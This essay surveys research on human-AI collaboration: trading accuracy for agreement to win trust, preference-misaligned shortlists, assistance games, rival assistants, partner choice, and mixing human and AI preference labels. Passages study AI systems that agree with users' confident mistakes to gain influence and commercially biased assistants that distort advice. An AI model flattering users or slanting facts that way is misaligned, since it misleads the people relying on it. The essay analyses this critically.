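A hospital that tests an AI alone on past cases learns how accurate the AI is, but not whether doctors will follow its advice. People tend to trust an assistant that agrees with them, so an assistant can lose influence by disagreeing, even when it is right.

The subject of the disagreement also matters. An assistant can correct the dispatcher about how much yoghurt the shelter will use, but not about whether speed matters more than fairness.

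### Buying trust with agreement

In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna model tasks with a ground truth. A person forms her own judgement, sees the AI's answer and then decides. When she feels sure, she always keeps her own answer. On the remaining cases, the hard ones, she follows the AI with probability 1 − d, where d is how often it disagrees with her when she feels sure. The team's error rate on hard cases is therefore

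(1 − d) × AI's error rate + d × her error rate

Suppose the dispatcher gets 40% of hard cases wrong, and the charity can choose between two assistants.

| | Accurate assistant | Agreeable assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own error on hard cases | 10% | 15% |
| How often it disagrees when she feels sure | 30% | 5% |
| How often she follows it on hard cases | 70% | 95% |
| Team's error on hard cases | 19% | **16%** |

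The agreeable assistant gives worse advice, but the team does better because the person takes the advice more often. The accurate assistant would have to disagree with her less than about 21% of the time for its team to do as well. Distrust also does more harm when the advice is better. Ten more points of disagreement add 3 points to the team's error with the accurate assistant and 2.5 with the agreeable one.

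The formula treats all disagreement alike, whether or not the AI is right. Suppose the dispatcher is right in 90 of 100 cases where she feels sure, and also faces 100 hard cases. An assistant that is never wrong disagrees with her in 10 of the first hundred, so she ignores it in 10% of the hard cases and gets 4 of those wrong. With her 10 confident mistakes, the team makes 14 errors. If the assistant instead agreed with those 10 mistakes and was perfect on the hard cases, the team would make only those 10 errors.

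This result depends on the assumption that nothing can change her mind when she feels sure, so correcting a confident mistake does some harm and no good. If the perfect assistant's warnings led her to fix more than 4 of those 10 mistakes, it would be the better choice. The model therefore suits people who don't listen when they are confident, and a charity would have to find out whether its dispatchers are like that.

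### One model or two

Amin and colleagues also work out what it costs to make a single AI model more agreeable. They adjust its settings in the direction that reduces disagreement fastest, and divide the increase in its loss on hard cases by the decrease in its disagreement loss. This ratio, the price of agreement, is at least

(λ / κ) × (distance to best hard-case settings / distance to most agreeable settings) × (−cos φ)

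Here φ is the angle between the gradients of the two losses. If both losses fall in the same direction, the formula is negative and there may be no trade-off. λ compares how sharply the two losses curve. κ is 2a − 1, where a is the person's accuracy when she feels sure, so the trade-off is larger when her confident judgements are less reliable.

The ratio of distances has the most striking effect. Suppose the model has one setting, x, with a disagreement loss of x² and a hard-case loss of (1 − x)². A small decrease in x then raises the hard-case loss by (1 − x)/x times as much as it lowers the disagreement loss. This ratio is 1 when x is 0.5, 9 when x is 0.1 and 99 when x is 0.01. The disagreement curve is almost flat near x = 0, so lowering x further barely reduces disagreement while the hard-case loss keeps rising.

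Their remedy is to train two models, one to match people's confident judgements and the other to be right on hard cases. Developers usually can't observe how sure a person feels, so the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident. They prove that this comes close to choosing with full knowledge of the person's confidence, provided that the models' own confidence sorts the cases well. The guaranteed gain over a single model is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of cases in which the person feels sure. That product is 0.25 if the person feels sure in half the cases, but only 0.09 if they feel sure in nine out of ten.

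The conclusion that one model is not enough rests on a proof about fairly simple models that can't fully adapt to both kinds of case. Two models and a rule for choosing between them amount to one larger model, and a big enough neural network could presumably learn the same behaviour.

The idea was tested on pictures of everyday objects, such as parachutes, and of dog breeds, which people find much harder to tell apart. The researchers used 4,644 labels that people gave to 500 pictures to simulate how people would answer and rely on advice for 4,054 test pictures. Nobody worked with the two-model system itself. The simulated people were right 65.1% of the time when working alone.

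| Type of AI | AI alone | Simulated team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| One model trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| One model trained for hard cases | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, with the more confident one advising | 82.6% | **75.1%** |

The two-model team beat the standard team by 6.0 percentage points and the best single-model team by 4.2. These are the relative gains of 9% and 6% given in the paper. People advised by the agreeing model did worse than people without help.

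However, the two-model system alone would have been right 82.6% of the time, so it fails the complementarity test by a wide margin. Only the models trained for hard cases and for the team's accuracy pass it. The two-model system is also far more accurate than the single models, which the researchers stopped training at about human accuracy. Some of the team's gain may therefore come from better advice rather than greater trust. Comparing the system with an equally accurate single model would help separate the two effects.

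It is also uncomfortable to train an AI to agree with people so that they will believe it later. A doctor who feels sure may treat its agreement as a second opinion and skip a test she would otherwise have ordered. The model does not include this harm. An assistant that gave no advice when she felt sure would also avoid contradicting her, without pretending to confirm her judgment, although silence may earn less trust than agreement.

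### A shortlist that disagrees with Alice

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies choices where the only ground truth is each person's own preferences. An algorithm makes a shortlist and a user picks from it, but she sometimes misjudges which option she would like best.

In one example, Alice uses a map app to choose between the motorway, the ring road and the back road. She would be happiest with the motorway and least happy with the back road. On her own, she picks the motorway 90% of the time and the ring road the other 10%, when she mistakenly thinks it is best.

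If an app ranks the routes exactly as she does and shows her the top two, she still picks the motorway only 90% of the time, because the route she sometimes picks by mistake is on the list. If the app instead ranks the back road second, it shows her the motorway and the back road, and she always picks the motorway. Song and colleagues call the second app misaligned because its ranking differs from hers, but it is better by the standard of value alignment because it gets her what she wants more often.

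They also prove a more general result. Suppose an algorithm ranks two options in the same order as the user, and a developer swaps them. The user becomes less likely to end up with the option that moved down and more likely to end up with each of the others. The swap therefore helps her if the two are her least favourite options, and hurts her if the one that moved down is her favourite. If only her favourite has value to her, the best algorithm ranks it first and all the others in the reverse of her order.

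Between those extremes, a swap tends to help if a third option is much better than both, the user is fairly accurate, and the two are far apart in her ranking. It tends to hurt if she is very inaccurate or both options are near the top.

The app must also identify Alice's favourite more reliably than she does. Suppose 20% of the users the app can't distinguish from Alice prefer the ring road, and all of these users, like Alice, confuse the two good routes one time in ten. Showing both good routes gives everyone a 90% chance of their favourite. Leaving out the ring road gives an average of 80%, because a fifth of these users never see the route they want. Leaving it out is better only if the app is wrong about fewer than 10% of them.

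We can't settle this from Alice's choices alone. If she takes the ring road one day in ten, she may be making a mistake or she may like variety.

### What helps Alice can hurt Bob

Suppose Bob uses the same app. His favourite is the ring road, and one time in ten he mistakes the back road for it. Of 100 users, 95 are like Alice and 5 are like Bob.

| What the app shows | Alice gets her favourite | Bob gets his favourite | Users out of 100 who get their favourite |
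| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three routes, as if there were no app | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| Motorway and ring road | 90% | 100% | 90.5 |
| Motorway and back road | 100% | 0% | **95** |
| Motorway and back road 5% of the time, otherwise motorway and ring road | 90.5% | 95% | 90.7 |

The shortlist that is best for Alice also has the highest total welfare, but it never includes the route Bob wants. It therefore doesn't achieve uplift, which requires every type of user to do better with the app than without it. Showing the motorway and the ring road doesn't achieve uplift either, because Alice gains nothing. The random mixture in the last row does, although its total welfare is well below the highest.

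Song and colleagues prove that an algorithm without randomness can always achieve the highest total welfare. If an algorithm chooses its shortlist at random, its expected welfare is an average over the shortlists it might show. That average can't exceed the welfare from the best shortlist, so always showing the best one does at least as well.

They also prove that a noisier algorithm sometimes achieves uplift where a more precise one doesn't. They expect a little noise to be enough in many cases. If an unusual option appears occasionally, the few people who love it will probably choose it, while most others will correctly ignore it.

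Randomness isn't always necessary. If Alice sometimes mistook the back road for the best route as well, then showing the motorway and the ring road would remove that mistake and help both users. More generally, Song and colleagues show that when people care only about their favourites and at least one option is nobody's favourite, a list of all the favourites achieves uplift. But if people have many different favourites, the list may become too long to be useful, and sometimes no algorithm can achieve uplift.

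Finding the best shortlist is hard in theory because the number of possible lists grows very quickly with the number of options. But in tests with 20 options and 720 types of user, a standard optimisation method took less than three minutes.

In one of their simulations, requiring uplift reduced the highest achievable welfare by about 3.5% in the worst case, from 0.989 to 0.954. They also used about 5,000 people's sushi rankings to design a menu of three kinds out of five, and added artificial mistakes to the diners' choices. Once diners chose accurately enough, any fixed menu helped a smaller share of them as their accuracy rose further. The menu with the highest total welfare helped considerably fewer people than one based on the most common ranking, which did fairly well on both total welfare and the share of people helped. The researchers couldn't separate real differences in taste from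 reporting mistakes in the data, so they treated every reported ranking as correct.

The totals also assume that everyone is equally picky, so that Bob's favourite is worth as much to him as Alice's is to her. If Bob's were worth more than 1.9 times as much, showing the motorway and the ring road would have the higher total. Uplift doesn't require this comparison, because it compares each type of user only with how they would do alone. But any type of user, however rare, can then block an app that helps everybody else.

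### Assistants that are unsure what you want

Song and colleagues assume that the designer already knows how preferences vary across the population. In an assistance game, the AI starts unsure what its user wants and learns while it helps. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a version in which a person and a robot take turns acting. They share a reward function, but only the person knows the value that determines what it rewards. The robot watches what she does, updates its probabilities for that value and chooses its next action.

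Suppose the food charity's assistant is helping a new dispatcher send a load. It estimates a 60% chance that she puts speed first and a 40% chance that she puts fairness first. Interrupting her with a question subtracts 1 point.

| Assistant's choice | If she puts speed first | If she puts fairness first | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send the load to the pantry | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Send it to the shelter | 2 | 10 | 5.2 |
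| Split it between them | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Ask her, then send it where she prefers | 9 | 9 | **9.0** |

The assistant should ask the dispatcher here whether she puts speed first. If she can't answer, it should split the load, which is nobody's first choice but avoids a bad result. Asking stops being worthwhile if the interruption lowers the score by more than 3 points, or if the assistant is already more than 87.5% sure that she puts speed first.

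*AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts this with RLHF, where training an assistant to give highly rated single answers discourages it from asking questions or hedging. It adds that an assistance game removes the incentive to deceive the user, because the assistant's score depends on what she wants rather than on her feedback.

An assistant that plays this game well will serve its user's wants even when that means contradicting her factual beliefs. The trust model doesn't distinguish between wants and beliefs.

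One objection is that planning under this kind of uncertainty takes too much computation. *AssistanceZero* gives this as a reason the approach remains poorly studied as a way to train assistants. The example has two possible preferences and one decision, whereas a real assistant would have to consider a huge number of possible preferences and how each action might change what it learns later.

The assistant also needs an accurate model of how people behave. Suppose a busy dispatcher answers "pantry" to every question to end the conversation. Her answer contains no information about her preferences, but an assistant that takes it at face value will send the load to the pantry. Its expected reward is 6.8 − 1 = 5.8, less than if it had split the load without asking. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* makes the general point that what an assistant can infer from one action depends on everything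 the person might have done in other circumstances.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a person's preferences to change from one round to the next, as when a dispatcher cares more about speed on Fridays. But it fixes the whole sequence of preferences before the game begins, so it doesn't cover changes that the system itself causes, as when a news feed gives its reader a taste for outrage.

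The standard game also has only one person. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a person who signals her preferences to an assistant that aims to maximise her utility, so she has little reason to mislead it. If the pantry and the shelter share an assistant, each may have a reason to exaggerate. The charity would also have to choose a welfare function to combine their preferences into one reward that the assistant could learn.

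Researchers have made more progress on asking fewer and better questions. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) presents a method for finding questions that increase the reward while interrupting the person as little as possible. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person whose earlier instructions left out something important. Their robot asks about the features it is unsure about and explains what the person should pay attention to. In simulations with few questions, targeting questions this way did up to 30.8% better than a standard method. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each helped the robot learn what people wanted, and combining them helped more.

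### Assistants that compete

All these approaches are meant to improve a single assistant. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether a user can do well with several assistants, each with goals that differ from hers. In one of their examples, a doctor consults AI systems from rival drug companies. Each system's goals are to help patients get better and to sell its own company's drug.

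Here is a version with invented numbers. Each company's assistant adds 3 points to its own drug.

| Treatment | Benefit to patient | Value to X's assistant | Value to Y's assistant | Average of the two assistants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug X | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Drug Y | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| No drug | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

If the choice is only between the two drugs, the average for each drug is the patient's benefit plus 1.5. The commercial biases cancel, so the average ranks the drugs as the doctor would, even though Y's assistant prefers the worse one.

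The theory requires some weighted average of the assistants' utilities, plus a constant, to stay within ε of the user's own utility for every action and every state of the world. If this holds, the user's expected utility in any equilibrium is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned assistant would give her. In an equilibrium, no developer can gain by changing only its own assistant's behaviour.

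To see why, suppose first that ε is zero. Any one of the assistants could switch to sharing all its information with the doctor, who would then choose the best treatment, whichever assistant had switched. In equilibrium no assistant gains by switching, so each one's utility is at least as high under the current results as under full honesty. The same is true of their average utility, which ranks results as the doctor does, so she does at least as well as she would with an honest adviser. When ε isn't zero, each side of this comparison can be off by ε, which gives the 2ε.

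The bottom row of the table shows how the argument can fail. Both companies would rather sell something than nothing, and this shared bias doesn't cancel out. The best possible match between the assistants' utilities and the patient's benefit is now off by 0.75, so the doctor could lose up to 1.5 points. If she prescribes each drug to half of the patients who need neither, each assistant gets 7 on average, the same as with no drug, so neither has a reason to correct her. Those patients get an average benefit of 5.5 instead of 7.

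In this model the assistants' advice concerns facts, such as which treatment will work, and their conflicting goals give them reasons to distort it. The basic theorem assumes that the user consults all the assistants, knows how each one behaves, and draws the right conclusions from what they tell her. Collina and colleagues prove similar results for a user who reports her beliefs honestly and usually, but not always, picks the option that looks best. They also prove a version for a user who tests all the assistants and then relies on the best one.

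One test of the averaging condition used a language model with one prompt to stand in for a person, and up to 100 rewordings of that prompt to stand in for imperfect assistants. On 1,000 ethical scenarios, the best weighted average of the assistants matched the simulated person substantially better than any single assistant. The same was true for film ratings and for real people's answers to opinion surveys.

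An average with freely chosen weights can't do worse than its best member, because that member can be given all the weight, so only the size of the improvement is informative. The reworded prompts also differ more or less at random, whereas real companies may share training data and commercial interests. These tests make the condition more plausible for differences of opinion than for a shared interest, such as the drug companies' interest in selling drugs.

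### Which partner people choose

Competition between assistants works better if people choose the ones that serve them best. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) tested how people choose a partner in a game where a person and an AI catch moving targets for a shared score. Each of the 287 participants played with two of five AI partners and said which they preferred, once with few targets on the screen and once with many.

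The "Ignorant" partner chased the most valuable sequence of targets, even if the person was already heading for one of them. The "Omit" partner planned the same way but left alone any target the person was about to catch. The other three built on Omit. One kept to the opposite half of the screen, one paused before choosing a new target, and one went for the least valuable targets.

| | Few targets | Many targets |
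| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorant chosen over its rival | 20% | 23% |
| Omit chosen over its rival | 65% | 62% |
| Better team score of the two | Ignorant, narrowly | Omit, but the difference could be due to chance |

People mostly rejected Ignorant, the partner that maximised its own performance, but they gave up little or nothing by choosing Omit instead. Ignorant caught more targets, but its human partners caught fewer. When there were few targets, people most often chose the partner that went for the least valuable ones (67% of the time), which lowered the team's score.

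Neither the person's own score nor the AI's had a noticeable effect on which partner people chose. They preferred partners whose scores were closer to their own, and they minded falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it. When there were few targets, people also disliked partners that took targets they were chasing. A model based on scores and behaviour predicted 62% of choices, while one based on questionnaire ratings predicted 81% to 84%. Predicting choices from ratings was easier because people who had just rated a partner as fun to play with had nearly stated their preference.

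In this game, Omit did well on both the team's score, which is objective, and people's choice of partner, which reflects their preferences. It did so by not duplicating the person's work, without flattering people or copying their mistakes. Designers may therefore be able to avoid part of the trade-off between trust and performance when a task can be divided. This is harder when the person and the AI have to give one answer to the same question.

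The game lasted only minutes and had low stakes, so people might choose differently in a hospital or a charity. But likeability would still affect results wherever people can switch an assistant off. For example, an assistant that saves 10 extra meals a day saves an average of 4 if the dispatcher uses it on 40% of days, while one that saves 8 and is used on 90% of days averages 7.2.

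## Dividing preference labelling between people and AI

People and AI can also divide the work of labelling the comparisons used to train an assistant. Human labels are expensive. *STATe-of-Thoughts* paid 33 cents a question, and at that rate a modest set of 47,124 comparisons would cost about $15,700. An AI can guess each person's choices at a much lower cost, but more accurately for some people than for others.

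Suppose the food charity wants 100 comparisons from its drivers and 100 from shelter residents, and can afford 40 human labels. The AI guesses the drivers' choices correctly 90% of the time and the residents' 60% of the time. If the charity picks 20 comparisons at random from each group and asks people about those, its labels will be 92% accurate for drivers and 68% for residents. If it gets all 40 human labels from residents instead, the figures are 90% and 76%, so average accuracy rises from 80% to 83%. If it knew which 40 of the AI's guesses about residents were wrong, it could ask about those and get every resident's label right.

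### Sending each comparison to a person or an AI

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2025) built a router, a rule that sends each comparison to a person or an AI. It uses features that are available before anyone labels the comparison, such as how complex the request is, whether it raises safety concerns and how similar the two answers are. To learn which features call for a person, they took comparisons that both people and an AI had labelled, trained reward models on many different mixtures of the human and AI labels, and measured each model's performance. They then fitted a model to predict each mixture's performance and chose the mixture with the best prediction.

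The chosen mixture beat both all-human and all-AI labels. This can happen because people's answers vary, so an AI label is sometimes more reliable than a human one. Ding and colleagues note that these experiments covered reward models and picking the best of several answers, but did not establish whether the gain carries over to training an assistant.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for the AI's mistakes more directly. GPT-4o labels every pair of answers, and the researchers fit a reward model to its labels. If GPT-4o usually preferred concise answers, the reward model learns to score them higher. A pair where GPT-4o chose the rambling answer then stands out, because the reward model gives the chosen answer the lower score. The method automatically reverses the most extreme of these labels and sends other doubtful pairs to people. It then fits a new reward model,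 adding extra copies of the human labels and leaving out many of the uncertain pairs, and repeats the process.

The researchers tested this on a set of conversations and a set of summaries. They trained an assistant on each kind of label and measured how often its answers beat those of the same model before preference training.

| Labels | Conversations | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All from GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
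| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels chosen by RLTHF | **58.1%** | **62.3%** |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The researchers attribute the improvement over all-human labels to leaving out noisy pairs. But the judge was another AI model, so the table partly measures an AI model's preferences.

RLTHF also assumes that the labels reflect a single set of preferences. This is reasonable for a company that wants a model to follow its own guidelines. But when the labels are supposed to represent many people, a label that departs from the general pattern may be someone's sincere choice, and a method that reverses such labels could erase it.

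In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an AI labels each new pair after seeing similar pairs that people have already labelled, so one human answer can help with many comparisons. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers how to split a budget between paying people to supply correct answers and paying them to compare answers from an AI. Its method picks the split that makes the final statistical estimate as precise as possible.

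### Rating facts together

Some labels can be checked against a ground truth, such as whether a sentence in an AI's answer is accurate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI check 1,918 such sentences. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's labels for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

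Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people could also see search results and quotations the AI had found. Also showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the 1.6-point gain from deferral may be slightly too high.

Later results on more varied tasks are weaker. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a gain of only 0.4 points over the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items, and the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

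*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found more room for improvement. People alone scored 62.5% and an AI alone scored 65.3%, but because they made different mistakes, always picking whichever was right would have given 78.0%. Yet the routers, which choose between the two, averaged 0.3 points below the better single source across 260 combinations of task and method, even though the researchers counted only the best router for each combination. The routers could not identify which source was wrong well enough to benefit from the differences.

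Preference labels are easier to divide between people and AI in one respect. When the charity wants to know what a resident prefers, her own answer is the standard, though her answers may vary somewhat. The router has to find the comparisons where the AI would wrongly predict her answer. It also has to weigh errors about her preferences against errors about a driver's.

### Whose labels should be accurate?

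Ding and colleagues use a social welfare function to divide preference labelling between people and AI. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), starts with a written profile of each person and a set of comparisons. An AI predicts the chance that each person would choose each answer, and WAPA selects which predictions to replace with the person's own label.

Each person's utility measures how accurately the training labels represent her:

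U = 1 − (expected squared errors on the comparisons she isn't asked about, added up) / (number of comparisons)

Suppose an AI assigns probabilities of 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% to the answers a resident would choose in four comparisons. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.49, so her utility is 1 − 0.70/4, or about 0.83. Asking her about the last comparison removes its error and raises her utility to about 0.95. An uninformed AI that always assigned 50% would give her a utility of 0.75.

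WAPA then maximises

J = sum over people of w × (U + 0.5)^ρ / ρ

where w is a person's priority weight. The exponent ρ does the same job as r in the earlier family of welfare functions: 1 gives a weighted average, and lower values favour people with low utility. In the paper's main setting, ρ is −5 and a designated group, such as the users an application is mainly for, has double weight.

The value of a question is then approximately

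expected gain in her utility × w × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Suppose two people have equal weights, the first has a utility of 0.5 and the second 0.9, and asking either one a question would raise that person's utility by the same small amount. With ρ at −5, the last factor is 1.0⁻⁶ = 1 for the first person and 1.4⁻⁶ ≈ 0.13 for the second, so the first person's question counts about 7.5 times as much. The shift of 0.5 lowers this ratio from 34 to 7.5. It would fall further, to about 3.8, if only the second person belonged to the designated group.

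The two kinds of priority can conflict, because a designated group may already be well represented. Ding and colleagues prove that when ρ is sufficiently negative, WAPA picks the set of questions that is best for the worst-served person, whatever the priority weights are, provided that this best set is unique.

### Choosing the questions

Nobody knows a person's answers before asking her, so WAPA estimates the AI's errors by consulting three other AI models. If the original AI gives an answer a probability p and the other models give it an average of m, the estimated error is

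m × (1 − p)² + (1 − m) × p²

When p is 80%, this is 0.16 if the others also average 80% and 0.46 if they average 30%, so a question is worth more when the models disagree with the original AI. WAPA picks the question with the largest estimated gain in welfare, updates that person's estimated utility and repeats until the budget runs out. It makes all its choices before anyone answers.

Always taking the largest available welfare gain gives the highest possible estimated welfare for the budget. This is because WAPA takes each person's most valuable questions first, and a person's weight never increases as their utility rises, so their next question never adds more welfare than their last.

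The proof covers *estimated* welfare, and the estimates can be badly wrong about the people who most need attention. Suppose a resident would choose the shelter, but all four models assign a 95% probability to her choosing the pantry. The true squared error is 0.90, but WAPA estimates it at 0.05, so it would probably never ask her. The method finds disagreements between models, so it can't detect an error they all share.

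### What a fifth of the labels achieved

Ding and colleagues tested WAPA on collections of personas, which are invented people with written profiles. These results are utilities in percent for one collection, named after Africa, with real labels on 20% of comparisons. The designated group is a randomly chosen tenth of the personas.

| Questions chosen | Average | Worst-served tenth | Designated group |
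| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| By WAPA, with equal weights and ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| By WAPA, with double weight for the group and ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| With full knowledge of the answers, same priorities | 96.7 | 95.1 | 99.6 |

WAPA does far better than random choice, but it gets only a little over half of the improvement in the average that full knowledge would allow.

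The exponent made little difference. With equal weights, lowering ρ from 1 to −5 raised the utility of the worst-served tenth by 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points across the four main collections. One reason is that the personas' utilities were close together, so at the starting values in the table, a question for someone in the worst-served tenth counts only about 1.25 times as much as one for an average person, far below 7.5. The other reason is that people the AI predicts badly have more errors to correct, so they get more questions even under a plain average, as in the charity's case.

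Ding and colleagues then used DPO to train assistants on the mixed labels. Under the main setting, WAPA recovered 75% to 86% of the gap in average utility between an assistant trained only on AI labels and one trained only on true labels. A rival method for choosing questions recovered 50% to 59%. WAPA's lead over that rival was small in absolute terms, at 0.30 to 0.52 percentage points of utility. Changing the welfare settings moved the results by at most 0.13 points in the two collections where they tested it. On this evidence, WAPA's advantage comes mostly from its estimates of where the AI is wrong, and only slightly from its welfare function.

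A model produced the personas' "true" preferences, and the researchers simulated each question by looking up the stored answer, so no person supplied any of these labels. Real people would waver, skip questions and want things their profiles don't mention. Thirteen human raters ranked some of the trained assistants' answers, and on average placed WAPA's about level with those of the assistant trained on all the true labels. But they were judging what would suit a described persona, not whether the answers satisfied them.

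The researchers also tested the choice of questions, without training an assistant, on the survey answers of 3,130 real Americans. The AI's predictions gave them an average utility of 42% to 44%. By the paper's formula, giving every option an equal chance would have scored at least 60%, so the AI was often confidently wrong. With WAPA's 20% of real answers added, utility was still below 60%, while the same number of real answers with equal chances everywhere else would have scored at least 68%. The AI was a small model, and a better one might do much better.

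### Testing the mixture

WAPA uses all three ideas that human-centred AI borrowed. Elicitation supplies the labels, and a welfare function determines whose accuracy matters most. Complementarity is the natural test of the mixture, meaning whether the mixed labels train a better assistant than human or AI labels alone.

By that test, RLTHF succeeded on its AI judge's scores, while WAPA's average fell short of the all-true labels. That comparison puts WAPA at a disadvantage, because WAPA used a fifth as many real labels. It would be fairer to compare the mixture with an assistant trained on that fifth alone, to test whether the AI labels add anything. The main experiments don't include this comparison, but the survey results show why it is worth running.

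The welfare function here is also narrower than the one the charity needs for its yoghurt, because it only distributes accuracy. To make a shared decision, the charity would need one welfare function to decide whom to ask and another to decide what to do with the answers.

### Predicting people instead of asking them

A developer who can predict what people would say may stop asking them. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, warn that this could disadvantage marginalised communities by taking away their chance to shape decisions that affect them.

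Simulating people's answers with AI can work for whole populations, but it is less reliable for smaller groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites research in which models given demographic descriptions reproduced overall patterns in US political surveys. According to *Population Fidelity* (2026), however, models can come close to a population's average answer while flattening the views of smaller groups within it. They also favour different groups on different topics, and this bias varies arbitrarily from model to model, so a developer can't fix it with one standard correction.

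Hu and colleagues tested how well 45 models predict the share of a group that chooses each answer to a question. On their scale, 0 is no better than assuming an even split and 100 is perfect. The best model scored 40.8. Scores fell when the models predicted a specific group instead of the general population. The average drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice, 5.0 for political groups and 1.2 for men or women. The researchers picked questions on which groups differ a lot, so the drop on typical questions is probably smaller. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger ones did better, so current models may well score higher.

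Hu and colleagues also found a problem that may be less likely to disappear as models improve. Training a model to follow instructions improved its predictions where people mostly agree but made them worse where people are most divided. They attribute this to training that rewards a single best answer. This is a problem for preference labelling because whose preferences get into the data matters most when people disagree.

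Giving a model better descriptions of people improves its predictions of their preferences only to a limited extent. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites earlier work in which describing a group in the prompt only modestly improved the match between the models' answers and the group's opinions. That earlier work also found that people aged 65 or older were among those the models represented least well by default. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) notes that a model can't distinguish between people with the same demographic profile. For example, two shelter residents of the same age, income and district would get the same predicted preference for yoghurt, even if one of them can't digest milk.

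WAPA partly addresses the objection because it assigns human labels where it estimates that the predictions are worst. But it doesn't guarantee that everyone gets a question, and people without a profile aren't in the pool. A developer could reserve a few questions for each person before WAPA allocates the rest. This would reduce estimated welfare somewhat, but it would also let the developer check for misconceptions that the models share.

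Part of the objection would still apply even if the predictions were perfect. Being asked for reasons sometimes changes people's minds, and predicting their preferences from a profile skips that step. Models also represented people at the food charity, but the participants had chosen those models, whereas someone whose preferences are predicted from a profile may not know that she has been given a vote.
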